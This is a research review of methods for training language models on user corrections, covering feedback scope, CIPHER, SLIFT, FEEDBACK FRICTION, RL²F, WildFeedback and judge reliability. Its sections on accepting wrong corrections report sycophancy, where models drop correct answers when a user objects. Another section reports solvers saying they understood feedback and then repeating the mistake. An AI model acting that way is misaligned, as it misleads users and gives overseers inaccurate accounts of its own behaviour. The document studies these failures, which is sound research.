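The scope of the feedback in the experiments was fairly easy to judge because the domain was explicit, as in "Be more concise when emailing my boss Jared." The user who objects to "cures" gives no such guidance. Stephan and colleagues also took their in-scope and near-scope test prompts from the same GPT-4 output as the training prompts, so any error GPT-4 made about the scope would have been in the test too.

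To see how much this could hide, suppose the user wants the change applied to every drug supported by a single trial, and that training works perfectly on whatever scope GPT-4 chooses. Each column of this invented example shows a different guess by GPT-4 at the scope the user wants.

| Question | Guess: drug D only | Guess: drugs with one trial | Guess: all medical claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does drug D help migraine? | changes | changes | changes |
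| Does drug E, tested in one trial, help asthma? | stays | changes | changes |
| Do antibiotics cure bacterial infections? | stays | stays | changes |
| When did the Haitian revolution begin? | stays | stays | stays |
| Overall score by the user's own scope | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Overall score by the guessed scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three models get full marks on test prompts that match the guess. Two of them score only 0.75 when judged by what the user meant, and they do different kinds of harm. The model trained with the wide guess hedges about well-established treatments, while the one trained with the narrow guess still says that drug E cures asthma, perhaps more reliably than before. A prompt that belongs inside the scope but is classed as near-scope trains the model to repeat the fault. GPT-4 would have classed the question about drug E this way, so the developer would have fine-tuned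 the model on its original, overconfident answer.

### Storing the preference as text

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a writing assistant that learns from its user's edits without changing the model's weights. In the paper's framework, PRELUDE, the assistant infers the preference behind each edit, and an algorithm called CIPHER stores that preference as a short description, such as "bullet points, brief". When a new text arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier texts, usually five, and a language model merges their stored preferences into one, which the assistant follows in its next draft. If the user changes little in that draft, CIPHER stores the same preference again; otherwise, the language model writes a new description to explain the edit.

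GPT-4 simulated the user for 200 rounds of summaries and 200 of emails. The simulated user's preferred style depended on the source of the text, for instance a children's story for news articles and bullet points for Wikipedia pages. The assistant, also GPT-4, wasn't told the source. The table gives the total number of tokens the simulated user changed.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
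| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for everything, inferred from the first five edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One preference for everything, updated after each edit | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, five similar texts | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The true preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

The second and third rows show the effect of too wide a scope. Applying one preference to every summary led to 20 to 35 percent more editing than learning nothing. For emails, the same approach reduced editing somewhat, possibly because the email styles were more alike, so a preference from the wrong source did less harm.

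CIPHER's summaries still needed five times as much editing as those of an assistant that knew the true preference. In 48 percent of summary rounds, the preference it inferred was closer to the correct one than to any of four others, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Gao and colleagues found that CIPHER failed most often at inferring the preference from the edit. For example, it often missed that the user wanted brevity. In a small check, three people edited 20 drafts and left 60 percent of CIPHER's unchanged, but they were following a preference the researchers had given them, so the check doesn't show how well CIPHER would infer their own preferences.

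The advantage of a stored description over a weight update is that the user can read and change it. But CIPHER doesn't record where a preference applies. It retrieves the preferences linked to the most similar past texts, even when none of those texts is close. This is adequate for a test in which the preferred style differs between Wikipedia pages and Reddit posts. It works badly for the migraine correction, because the scope of that correction depends on the evidence for a drug, and a question about a drug with one trial is worded much like a question about a drug with fifty.

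In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) present software that turns corrections to coding assistants into rules. It records each rule's conditions and exceptions, and whether its scope is all tasks or one project. If the scope remains unclear, the rule stays inactive. Before each turn, the software selects the rules that apply, and where possible it checks the assistant's work against them.

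On new tasks in one test, GPT-5.6 Sol violated a simulated user's preferences in 39.2 percent of rounds, compared with 81.5 percent for the best rival memory system. Little of this difference came from getting the scope right. Showing the assistant only the relevant rules, instead of all of them, reduced the violation rate by 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points across the settings tested, and the checks had a larger effect in this test. The measure counts only violations of preferences that apply, so it doesn't directly penalize an assistant for following a rule where it doesn't belong. The assistants' task scores stayed about the same, which is some evidence that misapplied rules did little damage.

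Several benchmarks test whether models apply a user's preferences where they don't belong. In an example from *PersEvalBench* (2026), a user who refuses to see tribute bands later asks for help choosing a restaurant, and the assistant recommends the "original" restaurant, comparing the choice to the user's rule for concerts. *OP-Bench* (2026) asks questions unrelated to the user's stored preferences and checks whether the answers bring those preferences in anyway. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) includes a check on whether a system respects exceptions the user has stated, and *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) measures whether irrelevant personal details reduce accuracy on ordinary benchmark questions. These tests cover information that a system stores or receives about a user, but a developer could ask similar questions before and after training on corrections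 to find out whether the new weights cause the same kind of error.

### Which prompts and which users

Scope has two dimensions, since a correction can cover more or fewer requests and more or fewer people. The migraine user might have made any of these four remarks:

| | This user only | Every user |
|---|---|---|
| This question | "Leave out the dosage, I know it already." | "Drug D has been tested in only one trial." |
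| Many questions | "Always name the trial, because I write leaflets." | "Don't call a drug a cure on the strength of one trial." |

C3PO controls which prompts a correction covers, but not which users. If a company trained its shared model to write concise emails to one user's boss, Jared, other users with a boss called Jared would get concise emails too. The company could instead give each user an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the shared model. Stephan and colleagues trained separate adapters for different pieces of feedback and added them together in pairs, with almost no loss of adherence to the feedback. Gao and colleagues object that fine-tuning a model for each user, even with adapters, may invalidate the results of safety tests that companies run before release.

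A company that trains one model for everyone has to filter personal preferences out of the feedback before training. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) has a language model decide whether a piece of feedback would improve the answer for another user who asks the same question. Factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems and missing crucial information count as relevant to everyone, but a request like "make it shorter" does not. A correction to the word "cures" would pass this filter because it identifies a factual error. The filter doesn't determine whether that correction should also apply to drug E, because it only considers other users who ask the same question.

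*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examines how far a change should carry over to other requests. Its system, SLIFT, splits each message into separate points, which the model to be trained then sorts. A point is a requirement if every fully valid answer to the request satisfies it, and an optional refinement if only some do. The system doesn't train on points that are unclear, unrelated or in conflict with the request. In the migraine reply, "not that it cures migraine" is a requirement. Mentioning the single trial is probably a refinement, because an answer could be accurate without it.

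SLIFT trains requirements into the model's default behaviour by self-distillation. For refinements, it trains a second adapter, the specialist, which takes the request and the default answer as input and either leaves the answer unchanged or outputs what to add. The specialist matters in real conversations because the model classed only about a fifth of the points there as requirements.

Li and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The scores below are for a 14-billion-parameter model. MemoryBench tests learning from simulated feedback, IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 compares the quality of answers.

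| Version | MemoryBench | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 53.2 | 69.7 | 66.4 |
| Refinements trained into the default behaviour | 51.1 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| Refinements discarded | 51.4 | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| Specialist trained only on cases where it should step in | 50.9 | 57.6 | 64.1 |

Training refinements into the default behaviour had almost the same effect as discarding them, so a refinement seems to help only when the model also learns when to use it. The last row supports this. A specialist trained without examples of answers it should leave alone lowered the model's IFEval score by 12 points, probably by adding refinements that broke instructions the default answer had followed. C3PO's near-scope prompts similarly provide examples where the model should change nothing. However, these scores measure general quality, and only indirectly measure how often a correction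 spread too far.

The specialist receives the request but no information about who is asking. If several users who write leaflets want the trial named, the specialist may learn to name it for anyone who asks about a drug. In their study of user edits, Misra and colleagues allow for a similar mismatch, since the people who use the trained model can differ from those whose edits trained it. Some self-distillation methods from 2026 train a model toward one user's preferences on purpose. But neither C3PO nor SLIFT was tested for whether one person's correction changes other people's answers. A developer could test this by training on one user's corrections and comparing the model's answers to other users' questions before and after the training.

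All these systems infer the scope from the feedback and its context, and none asks the corrector, though asking needn't take long. After the migraine reply, the developer's software could show the user the questions about drug E and antibiotics and ask which of those answers should also change. The user's choice would correct GPT-4's guess before training started. Too many questions would be a nuisance, and *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) treats it as an error when an assistant asks about something the user has already answered. The software could therefore ask the user who objected to "cures" but skip the question for the user who wrote "when emailing my boss Jared", since that phrase already gives the scope.

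## Whether models carry out the corrections they are given, 2023–2026

A model usually has to make the change, even when the corrector states the scope exactly. ILF, C3PO and many preference pairs rely on a model's revisions, and the self-distillation methods of 2026 use a model's predictions after it reads the correction. If the model misses the point of a correction, as it did in about two in five of the refinements that Scheurer and colleagues selected, the developer trains on a faulty answer as if it were corrected.

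*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two leading models each wrote a long explanation of a sum about pencils and erasers, and the user asked both to "be concise". One model condensed its explanation. The other said it would keep its responses concise but rewrote nothing, because it mistook the request for an instruction about later turns. In ILF, that reply would be one of the candidate refinements, and if the judge selected it, the developer would be training the model to respond to the original question with a promise to be concise instead of an answer.

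### Feedback written with the answer key

In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use nearly perfect feedback. A solver model attempts a problem. If it fails, a feedback model is given the right answer, along with a full worked solution if the dataset has one, and explains the error. Software then masks the answer in the explanation, including the letter of the right option or any known alias, so the solver can't copy it. The solver sees all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them, and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

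The nine tasks covered competition mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, trivia, and multiplication of five-digit numbers. Feedback came in three grades. In the lowest, the solver was told only that its answer was incorrect. The other two gave an explanation written with access to the answer key, by the solver's own model in the middle grade and by a stronger model in the highest. Accuracy rose with each grade, but then levelled off.

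Jiang and colleagues compared the results with a ceiling, the accuracy a solver could reach if it fully used the feedback it received. The ceiling was below 100 percent where the feedback was flawed. After ten rounds, the best models were 15 to 25 percent below the ceiling on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 3 to 8 percent below it on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

The GPQA shortfall is small but odd, because each question has only four options. A solver that never repeated a rejected option would find the right one by its fourth attempt, even without reading any explanation. A solver that fails ten times has almost certainly repeated an answer already marked wrong.

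No model scored above 20 percent on a multiplication task altered to use base 16. The feedback included the intermediate products and masked only the final sum. The ceiling accounts for mistakes in the feedback but not for a solver's errors in base-16 addition, so this result is weaker evidence that models ignore feedback.

To find out why problems remained unsolved, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini read the exchanges and sort the failures. These are the results for Claude 3.7, a model from Anthropic:

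| Task | Solver didn't use the feedback | Feedback was at fault | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 64.6% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 72.4% | 25.0% | 2.6% |
| GPQA | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Two people checked 50 errors from each task and agreed with o4-mini 96 percent of the time. But the first category probably mixes solvers that ignored the feedback with solvers that tried to follow it and couldn't. In one example, the problem was to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. Llama-4-Scout, a model from Meta, received feedback that the boundary of the region is slanted. It restated this correctly, but then described the region as a square and gave the same wrong answer as before, 1/4 instead of 1/2. Whether a solver ignored the feedback or failed to follow it matters little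 to a developer collecting refinements, because the target is wrong either way.

A developer cannot find out whether a model will carry out a correction by asking it. Solvers answered yes more than 95 percent of the time when asked whether they understood the feedback. They also answered yes more than 96 percent of the time when asked whether they would update their view, but then often repeated the mistake.

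### Possible explanations

Jiang and colleagues looked for a cause of this resistance to correction and ruled out several. Solvers were no more resistant on questions about famous people and things, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Resistance didn't clearly increase with problem length either, since one model improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit. Different models also got stuck on different questions. Of the GPQA questions that at least one of three Llama models failed, all three failed only 6.9 percent.

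The explanation that fared best was confidence. The researchers drew 50 answers to the same question from a solver, grouped them by final answer, and computed the semantic entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i P(C_i) \log P(C_i),$$

where $P(C_i)$ is the estimated probability of group $i$. If all 50 answers agree, the entropy is 0, and if they split evenly between two, it is 0.69. The researchers compared this with the share of the possible improvement that a solver achieved. If accuracy rises from 40 to 70 percent, for instance, the solver has achieved half of what was possible. This share was close to zero where entropy was lowest and between 0.4 and 0.8 where it was higher.

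However, the solver already had the feedback in its prompt when it produced the 50 answers. A solver that repeats its old answer regardless of the feedback will have low entropy for that reason alone, so entropy may partly measure the resistance it is meant to explain. Another measure, the average probability of the tokens in the solver's answer, predicted which first answers were right but poorly predicted which wrong ones would improve.

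Raising the randomness of the solver's answers from round to round hardly helped. Drawing 25 answers and discarding any that the solver had already given helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the ceiling. This method also works only when the earlier answers are known to be wrong. In the migraine example, it could discard the exact sentence "Yes, drug D cures migraine" and still accept a paraphrase with the same fault.

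### Newer models

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 newer frontier models on seven benchmarks. It compared five independent attempts at a task to up to five successive attempts with feedback after each failure. On CLBench DKR, which tests reasoning in specialised domains, no model solved more than about 14 percent of the 28 tasks with independent attempts. With feedback, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 solved 50 percent. Both methods allowed five attempts, so extra tries can't explain the difference.

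This is good evidence that a strong 2026 model can use feedback. But the feedback sometimes revealed more than it did in the 2025 experiment. On programming tasks it could include the expected output, and some critics could see the grading rubric. The results therefore don't show whether newer models would reach the ceiling when software masks the answer. Even in 2025, results varied by task. Yen and colleagues cite RefineBench, a 2025 test in which targeted feedback brought frontier models close to full marks.

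Models also differ in how well they use feedback, and their scores without feedback predict this poorly. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst models on three of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Five independent attempts | Up to five attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF (complex instructions) | 33.3 | 6.7 |
| MBPP Pro (programming) | 18.5 | 31.1 |
| HumanEval Pro (programming) | 10.8 | 51.7 |

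On HumanEval Pro, models that performed similarly without feedback performed very differently with it. Yen and colleagues simulated a developer who picks a model using ten trial tasks and then uses it with feedback on new ones. The models picked by independent attempts solved an average of 70.8 percent of the new tasks, while those picked by three attempts with feedback solved 96.8 percent, and the feedback trial cost less. Developers who need a model to refine answers should therefore test candidates on that task.

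Some models in the study resubmitted the same attempt unchanged. Others addressed every point in the feedback but broke a requirement that the earlier attempt had met. ILF's judge checks only whether the feedback was followed, so it would miss this second failure.

Accuracy can also rise over several turns because the model tries again. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) separated this effect from the effect of feedback on four kinds of reasoning task. Repeated attempts explained a large share of the improvement, and a model's feedback on its own work added little to a plain retry. Feedback from the best external teachers added a substantial benefit, but results depended more on the student's ability to use feedback than on which teacher gave it. Feedback from users also helps. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, models fixed the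 problem in 9 to 35 percent more cases when they could see the feedback, and small models gained most.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined six small models that act by calling software tools. When a transcript contained a failed call and its error message, all six became more likely to write that exact call. When the models always chose the most probable token, they repeated the failed call word for word in 19 percent of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from the presence of the call in the text, regardless of what the error message said.

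That experiment used software error messages rather than corrections from people, and larger models may behave differently. But a refinement prompt has the same structure. For the migraine answer, it would contain "cures" twice, in the original answer and in the user's objection. A developer who uses a small model to save money should check how often it repeats the faulty words.

### Accepting a wrong correction

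A model can be right to resist a correction. One of Jiang and colleagues' examples is a question about which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, or Green Revolution. Llama-4-Scout chose wheat and mentioned the plant breeder Norman Borlaug. It chose wheat again after being told to look for an earlier crop. Histories usually begin the Green Revolution with Borlaug's wheat in Mexico, so the error was probably in the answer key.

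The opposite error is to give up a right answer because someone objects to it. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that AI assistants often abandoned correct answers after a user merely questioned them. GPT-3.5 did much the same with no user involved in Huang and colleagues' tests of self-correction.

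Suppose a user replies to the corrected migraine answer, "You should have said it cures migraine." A refinement model that always complies will put the false claim back, and the new answer will pass ILF's judge because it incorporates the feedback.

Making a model more compliant reduces one error and increases the other. Let $c$ be the share of corrections that are right, $a$ the probability that the model follows a right correction, and $b$ the probability that it follows a wrong one. If right corrections always concern bad answers and wrong corrections always concern good ones, the share of good answers after revision is

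$$c\,a + (1 - c)(1 - b).$$

Take 100 corrections, of which 80 are right:

| Refinement model | Good answers after revision | Good answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Follows 60% of corrections, right or wrong | 56 | 12 |
| Follows 90% of corrections, right or wrong | 74 | 18 |
| Follows 90% of right corrections and 20% of wrong ones | 88 | 4 |

The second model is better overall than the first but spoils 50% more answers. If only half the corrections were right, both would end with 50 good answers, and if fewer than half were right, complying more often would do more harm than good. The third model does best because it can tell right corrections from wrong ones. To do that, a model needs knowledge or a way to check, such as looking up the trial of drug D.

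Accuracy after feedback is an incomplete measure. Jiang and colleagues gave feedback only on answers that the answer key marked wrong, so a model that gave way to every objection would not have scored lower for doing so. A fuller test would also include mistaken objections to correct answers and count how often the model kept its answer.

### Training models to use feedback

Klissarov and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, treat the use of feedback as a skill that a model can learn through training. Their method, RL²F, turns ordinary problems with checkable answers into conversations:

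1. A student model attempts a problem, and software checks the answer.
2. If the answer is right, the conversation ends with a reward of 1.
3. If it is wrong, a teacher model gives a hint without revealing the answer, and the student tries again.
4. If the student reaches the maximum number of turns without a right answer, the reward is 0.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the student on these rewards.

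The teacher can be the same model as the student, because its advantage comes from seeing the reference solution or the results of program tests. In a check of teachers' hints, only about 0.3 percent seemed to reveal the solution.

The researchers first trained Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, on olympiad mathematics problems. Ordinary fine-tuning and single-turn reinforcement learning improved its first attempts about as much as RL²F did, but its lead kept growing over later turns only with RL²F. They then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on harder mathematics. With a teacher's help, Flash came close to the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2, a set of applied mathematics problems.

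The untrained Flash often repeated itself. On one differential equation, it addressed the teacher's objection in its reasoning but kept its answer. After the next hint, it gave the same answer without any reasoning. The trained model changed its approach twice and reached the right solution.

Although the training used only mathematics, the skill carried over to other subjects. The table gives the scores of three versions of Flash, each working with a teacher.

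| Task | Untrained | Single-turn reinforcement learning | RL²F |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

Single-turn training made almost no difference. RL²F raised the average by about 7 points, two-thirds of which came from the language puzzles.

On ten further tasks with no teacher, RL²F raised the average score by about 5 points. The model got better at navigating mazes (from 75.0 to 87.5) and worse at editing code (from 21.3 to 18.7). Scores changed little on the two tasks closest to dealing with a user's wishes, rising from 29.3 to 32.5 for eliciting preferences and from 69.3 to 69.6 for recommending films. These results are encouraging for corrections that point out an error, but less so for corrections about what a user wanted.

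In another version, the student also learned to predict the teacher's hints without seeing the solution. It could then criticise and correct its own attempts, and did better than a student with a privileged teacher. This qualifies the earlier finding that models can't correct their own reasoning, at least for a model specially trained on checkable problems. It is also unclear how much of RL²F's benefit comes from the hints. Telling the trained student only that its answer was wrong would help to show how much it gains from using feedback better and how much from making better second attempts.

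Klissarov and colleagues ask whether their training might encourage sycophancy, and leave the question to further research. It might, because the teacher responds only to wrong answers, so a student can learn that any objection means it was wrong. The reward also does not favour keeping a right answer under pressure. A developer could add conversations in which the teacher objects to right answers and reward the student for keeping them, but this requires problems with known answers, which most user corrections lack.

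*Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, teaches models to ask for what they are missing. It uses a similar arrangement of student and teacher, with 2,000 olympiad problems for the mathematics training. Online reinforcement learning, which updates the model as it practises, worked much better than fine-tuning on successful conversations. Training on mathematics improved how models used feedback on code, and vice versa.

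The trained models also did better, and made fewer premature attempts, on problems that revealed essential information only over several turns, even though every training problem had been complete from the start. But this training alone did little to make the models ask questions, so Cook and colleagues added an earlier stage called Q-priming. After a wrong attempt at turn $t$, the software replaces the student's response with a question, with probability $0.75^t$ (75 percent at the first turn, 56 percent at the second and 42 percent at the third). The student model writes the question with the solution in view, so that it asks about something useful, and then trains on the resulting conversations without seeing the solution.

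Both methods improve what a model does within a conversation, but Klissarov and colleagues note that they haven't turned these short-term changes into lasting knowledge. A model trained with either method could still write the refinements for ILF or for preference pairs, and one trained to ask questions might also ask the corrector about the scope of a correction.

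## Corrections found in ordinary conversations, 2024–2026

Most of the corrections in these experiments came from paid annotators, researchers or other models. Companies that run chatbots also receive corrections they didn't ask for, because users who dislike an answer often say so in their next message. Two public collections let outside researchers study such messages. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations with 25 language models, collected from a website where people compare models. WildChat holds conversations with OpenAI's GPT models, which people could use for free in exchange for sharing their logs. In 2026, researchers also used WildChat for self-distillation.

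### What dissatisfied users write

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* sorts users' reactions into four kinds of negative feedback and one kind of praise. One of the researchers read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and excluded any that were offensive or not in English. The remaining 223 contained 101 reactions. The examples in this table are invented.

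| Kind of reaction | Example, after "Yes, drug D cures migraine" | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "I mean, is there evidence that drug D helps migraine?" | 37 |
| Pointing out a fault, with information about it or a fix | "You should have said it cut migraine days in one trial." | 18 |
| Pointing out a fault, with nothing more | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | "Was that in a proper trial?" | 24 |
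| Praise | "Thanks, that helps." | 9 |

About a third of the conversations contained at least one reaction, but only 18 of the 101 were like the migraine user's. Someone who rephrases a request shows what they wanted without saying what was wrong with the answer. The researchers suggest making a preference pair from each such case, with the answer to the second wording preferred, which assumes that it is the better answer.

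Hancock and colleagues' 2019 chatbot received less unprompted feedback. A sample of 100 conversations contained 11 cases, although annotators found 48 errors in it. The researchers think people expect more of newer models and talk to them more naturally. But the older bot only made small talk, and people have less reason to complain about a clumsy remark about hobbies than about a computer program that doesn't work.

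To search the whole collection, the researchers prompted an open model, Mixtral-8x7B, to find and classify the reactions. On the conversations they had labelled by hand, it flagged 134 passages, of which 58 were correct (a precision of 43 percent). It found 58 percent of the true cases (its recall) and chose the right category for 38 of the 58. Some of the false alarms were debatable. After asking how the model worked, one user wrote, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral classified this as a request for clarification, but the annotator considered it a new question.

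The full search found 173,859 pieces of feedback, with about fifteen negative for every positive one. The researchers point out that a complaint may get the user a better answer, while thanks have little practical use.

They then fine-tuned models on 8,448 answers that had received praise. In 77 percent of comparisons, a human judge preferred the largest model's answers after fine-tuning to its answers before. Much of that improvement probably came from learning how a chat assistant writes. When GPT-4 was the judge, the figure was 78 percent for praised answers and 75 percent for the same number of randomly chosen ones. Adding answers that had drawn complaints raised the 78 percent figure to 79. This last step used KTO, a method that needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. The label doesn't include what the user wrote, so the migraine user's correction has the same effect on training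 as "That's wrong."

### Turning complaints into preference pairs

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, used more of what users wrote. They worked with the 148,715 WildChat conversations that had several turns, in five steps:

1. GPT-4o checks every user message against nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision or pointing out a factual error.
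2. GPT-4o summarises the user's preferences from the flagged messages, for example that the user prefers concise and direct answers.
3. The software takes the conversation up to the answer that drew the reaction and uses it as the prompt.
4. A model writes a preferred answer, with the summary as its standing instructions.
5. The researchers fine-tune a model on the preferred answers and then train it with DPO on the pairs.

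The data comes in two versions. In the first, GPT-4o writes the preferred answer, and the rejected answer is the one the user complained about. In the second, the model being trained writes both answers but is given the summary only for the preferred one. The second version is on-policy, but its rejected answer is no longer the one the user complained about.

The second step also affects the scope of a correction. GPT-4o could summarise the migraine reply as "The user prefers medical claims that match the evidence", which would also apply to replies about drug E but leaves out the trial. It could also write "The user wants to know that drug D cut migraine days in one trial", which keeps the trial result but applies to only one question. GPT-4o's instructions require preferences based on the feedback, in complete sentences, but don't specify how general they should be.

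Shi and colleagues checked 500 pairs by asking GPT-4o which answer was better. Given the user's preferences as a checklist, GPT-4o chose the intended answer more than 70 percent of the time when GPT-4o had written it, and about half the time when a smaller model had. Without the checklist, it often chose the answer written without knowledge of the user's preferences. They discarded the smaller models' pairs that failed this check, which left between 9,194 and 11,509 pairs for each model. They kept all 20,281 GPT-4o pairs, including those that would have failed.

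Training on the GPT-4o pairs raised the length-adjusted score of Phi 3, a small model from Microsoft, from 24.3 to 34.9 percent on AlpacaEval 2. Most of that gain didn't depend on user feedback, since Phi 3 reached 32.5 percent after training on pairs in which GPT-4o had answered prompts from UltraFeedback and chosen the better of its own two answers. For Qwen 2, the UltraFeedback pairs did slightly better than the pairs based on user feedback, at 40.6 percent against 39.4. When each model wrote its own pairs, those based on user feedback were ahead by 1 to 4 points for all three models tested. The two sets of pairs used different prompts, so this lead may not be due to the feedback.

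GPT-4o marked dissatisfaction in about 9 percent of the WildChat conversations, far less than the earlier taxonomy would suggest. Using that five-category taxonomy, Mixtral had found feedback in 485 of the first 1,000. Mixtral flags too much, and the taxonomy includes requests for clarification, which don't necessarily mean that a user is unhappy. Estimates of how often people correct chatbots therefore depend heavily on the definition and the model used.

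### Whether the content of a complaint helps

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether the content of a complaint is more useful for training than the mere fact that the user was dissatisfied. They took questions whose first answers had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write two sets of new answers. It was given only the question for the first set, and the old answer and the complaint as well for the second. They then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 answers of each kind, always with the original question as the prompt.

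The researchers tested the models on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions that people wrote for the test. WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users, and the researchers used 500 of them. The table gives the results for training data from WildChat.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
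| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Polarity only, with KTO | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random questions | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to questions that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the content of complaints gave the best scores on MT-Bench but much lower scores on WildBench than leaving it out. With data from LMSYS-Chat-1M, it raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score, left Mistral's unchanged, and lowered both models' WildBench scores. The third row shows how much the models gained just from imitating GPT-4o-mini.

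Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. Training on failed questions may help with easy tasks but not hard ones. Or the model may learn from the complaints to guess at wishes the user hasn't expressed, which does harm on WildBench because users already state exactly what they want in its requests. The second explanation fits the way they built the training examples. Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The training example pairs the vegan recipe with the first request, so the model learns to give vegan recipes to people who asked only for pasta. If this explanation is right, the harm comes from applying corrections too broadly, and the methods described earlier for limiting scope might reduce it.

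Errors in detecting complaints may also have contributed. When Liu and colleagues tested their detection prompt on whole conversations they had labelled themselves, 61 percent of the messages it flagged as feedback were feedback. In a test that separated praise from complaints, only 30 percent of the messages it labelled negative were negative. If a supposed complaint is actually a new question, the method trains the model to answer that question before the user has asked it. For example, if a user asks about drug D and then about its price, the model would be trained to respond to the first question with an answer about the price.

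### Planted errors and real complaints

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, from September 2026, the three researchers who devised the taxonomy argue that user feedback is useful and that common evaluation methods hide this. Real conversations rarely come with a known right answer, so they first planted errors in good answers. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash damage each answer in four ways, changing as little as possible.

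| Planted error | Example |
|---|---|
| Reversed cause and effect | The answer blames high inflation on a rise in interest rates, when inflation caused the rise. |
| Missing crucial detail | A command for deleting inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account. |
| Wrong name or thing | The answer recommends the wrong software library. |
| Reversed logic | An installation goes ahead only if the user is not an administrator. |

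People checked 64 of these answers and confirmed that 92 percent were wrong. Gemini also wrote a short, casual complaint about each error. A model then refined every damaged answer twice, once with the complaint and once with only a request to improve the answer. The researchers did the same with 1,000 real complaints from public conversations. They used a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, for the refinements. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each refinement had resolved the complaint.

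| Refinements that resolved the issue | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, small model | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% |

(For the small model on planted errors, the paper's text gives 42.7 and 77.9 percent.)

The complaints about planted errors had three levels of detail. The small model resolved about 10 percentage points more issues when the complaint indicated only that the answer was wrong, 17 more when it identified the problem, and 32 more when it included the fix. Xu and colleagues derived the same order for their idealised learner, but with much larger differences.

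### Judges that miss genuine fixes

The researchers then gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the conversation and both refinements, without the complaint, and had it pick the better one. On real complaints, it picked the refinement made without feedback more often, by 55.4 to 32.5 percent for the large model and 51.8 to 35.0 percent for the small one.

This isn't necessarily a mistake, because both refinements may have fixed the problem and the one the judge preferred may be better written. So the researchers looked only at cases where the refinement made with feedback had resolved the issue and the other hadn't. On real answers, the judge preferred the fixed answer in 34 percent of 215 such cases for the large model and 54 percent of 274 for the small one. The judge did better on planted errors, choosing the fixed answer in 54.6 percent of cases for the large model and 80.8 percent for the small one.

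The judge preferred the original answer to the damaged one at least 96 percent of the time when the planted error was the only difference between them. Comparing two refinements of the same answer is harder because they can differ in many places. The refinements made without feedback contained more style changes, and the researchers think the judge gave polish too much weight.

They also suspect that a model is bad at judging fixes it couldn't have made itself. They tested this by having Gemini 3 Flash judge the small model's refinements of answers with planted errors. Gemini chose the fixed answer 87.7 percent of the time on questions where it had repaired the error unaided, and 72.2 percent of the time where it had needed the complaint. The second group may simply contain harder questions, but either way the judge is less reliable on corrections that tell the model something it didn't know.

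Many training pipelines let a judge choose among refinements or label the better of two answers. The study's figures allow a rough estimate of the downside for a developer who makes both refinements for each real complaint, keeps the one the judge prefers, and breaks ties with a coin toss.

| Training targets that resolve the complaint | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep the refinement made without feedback | 70% | 26% |
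| Always keep the refinement made with feedback | 89% | 53% |
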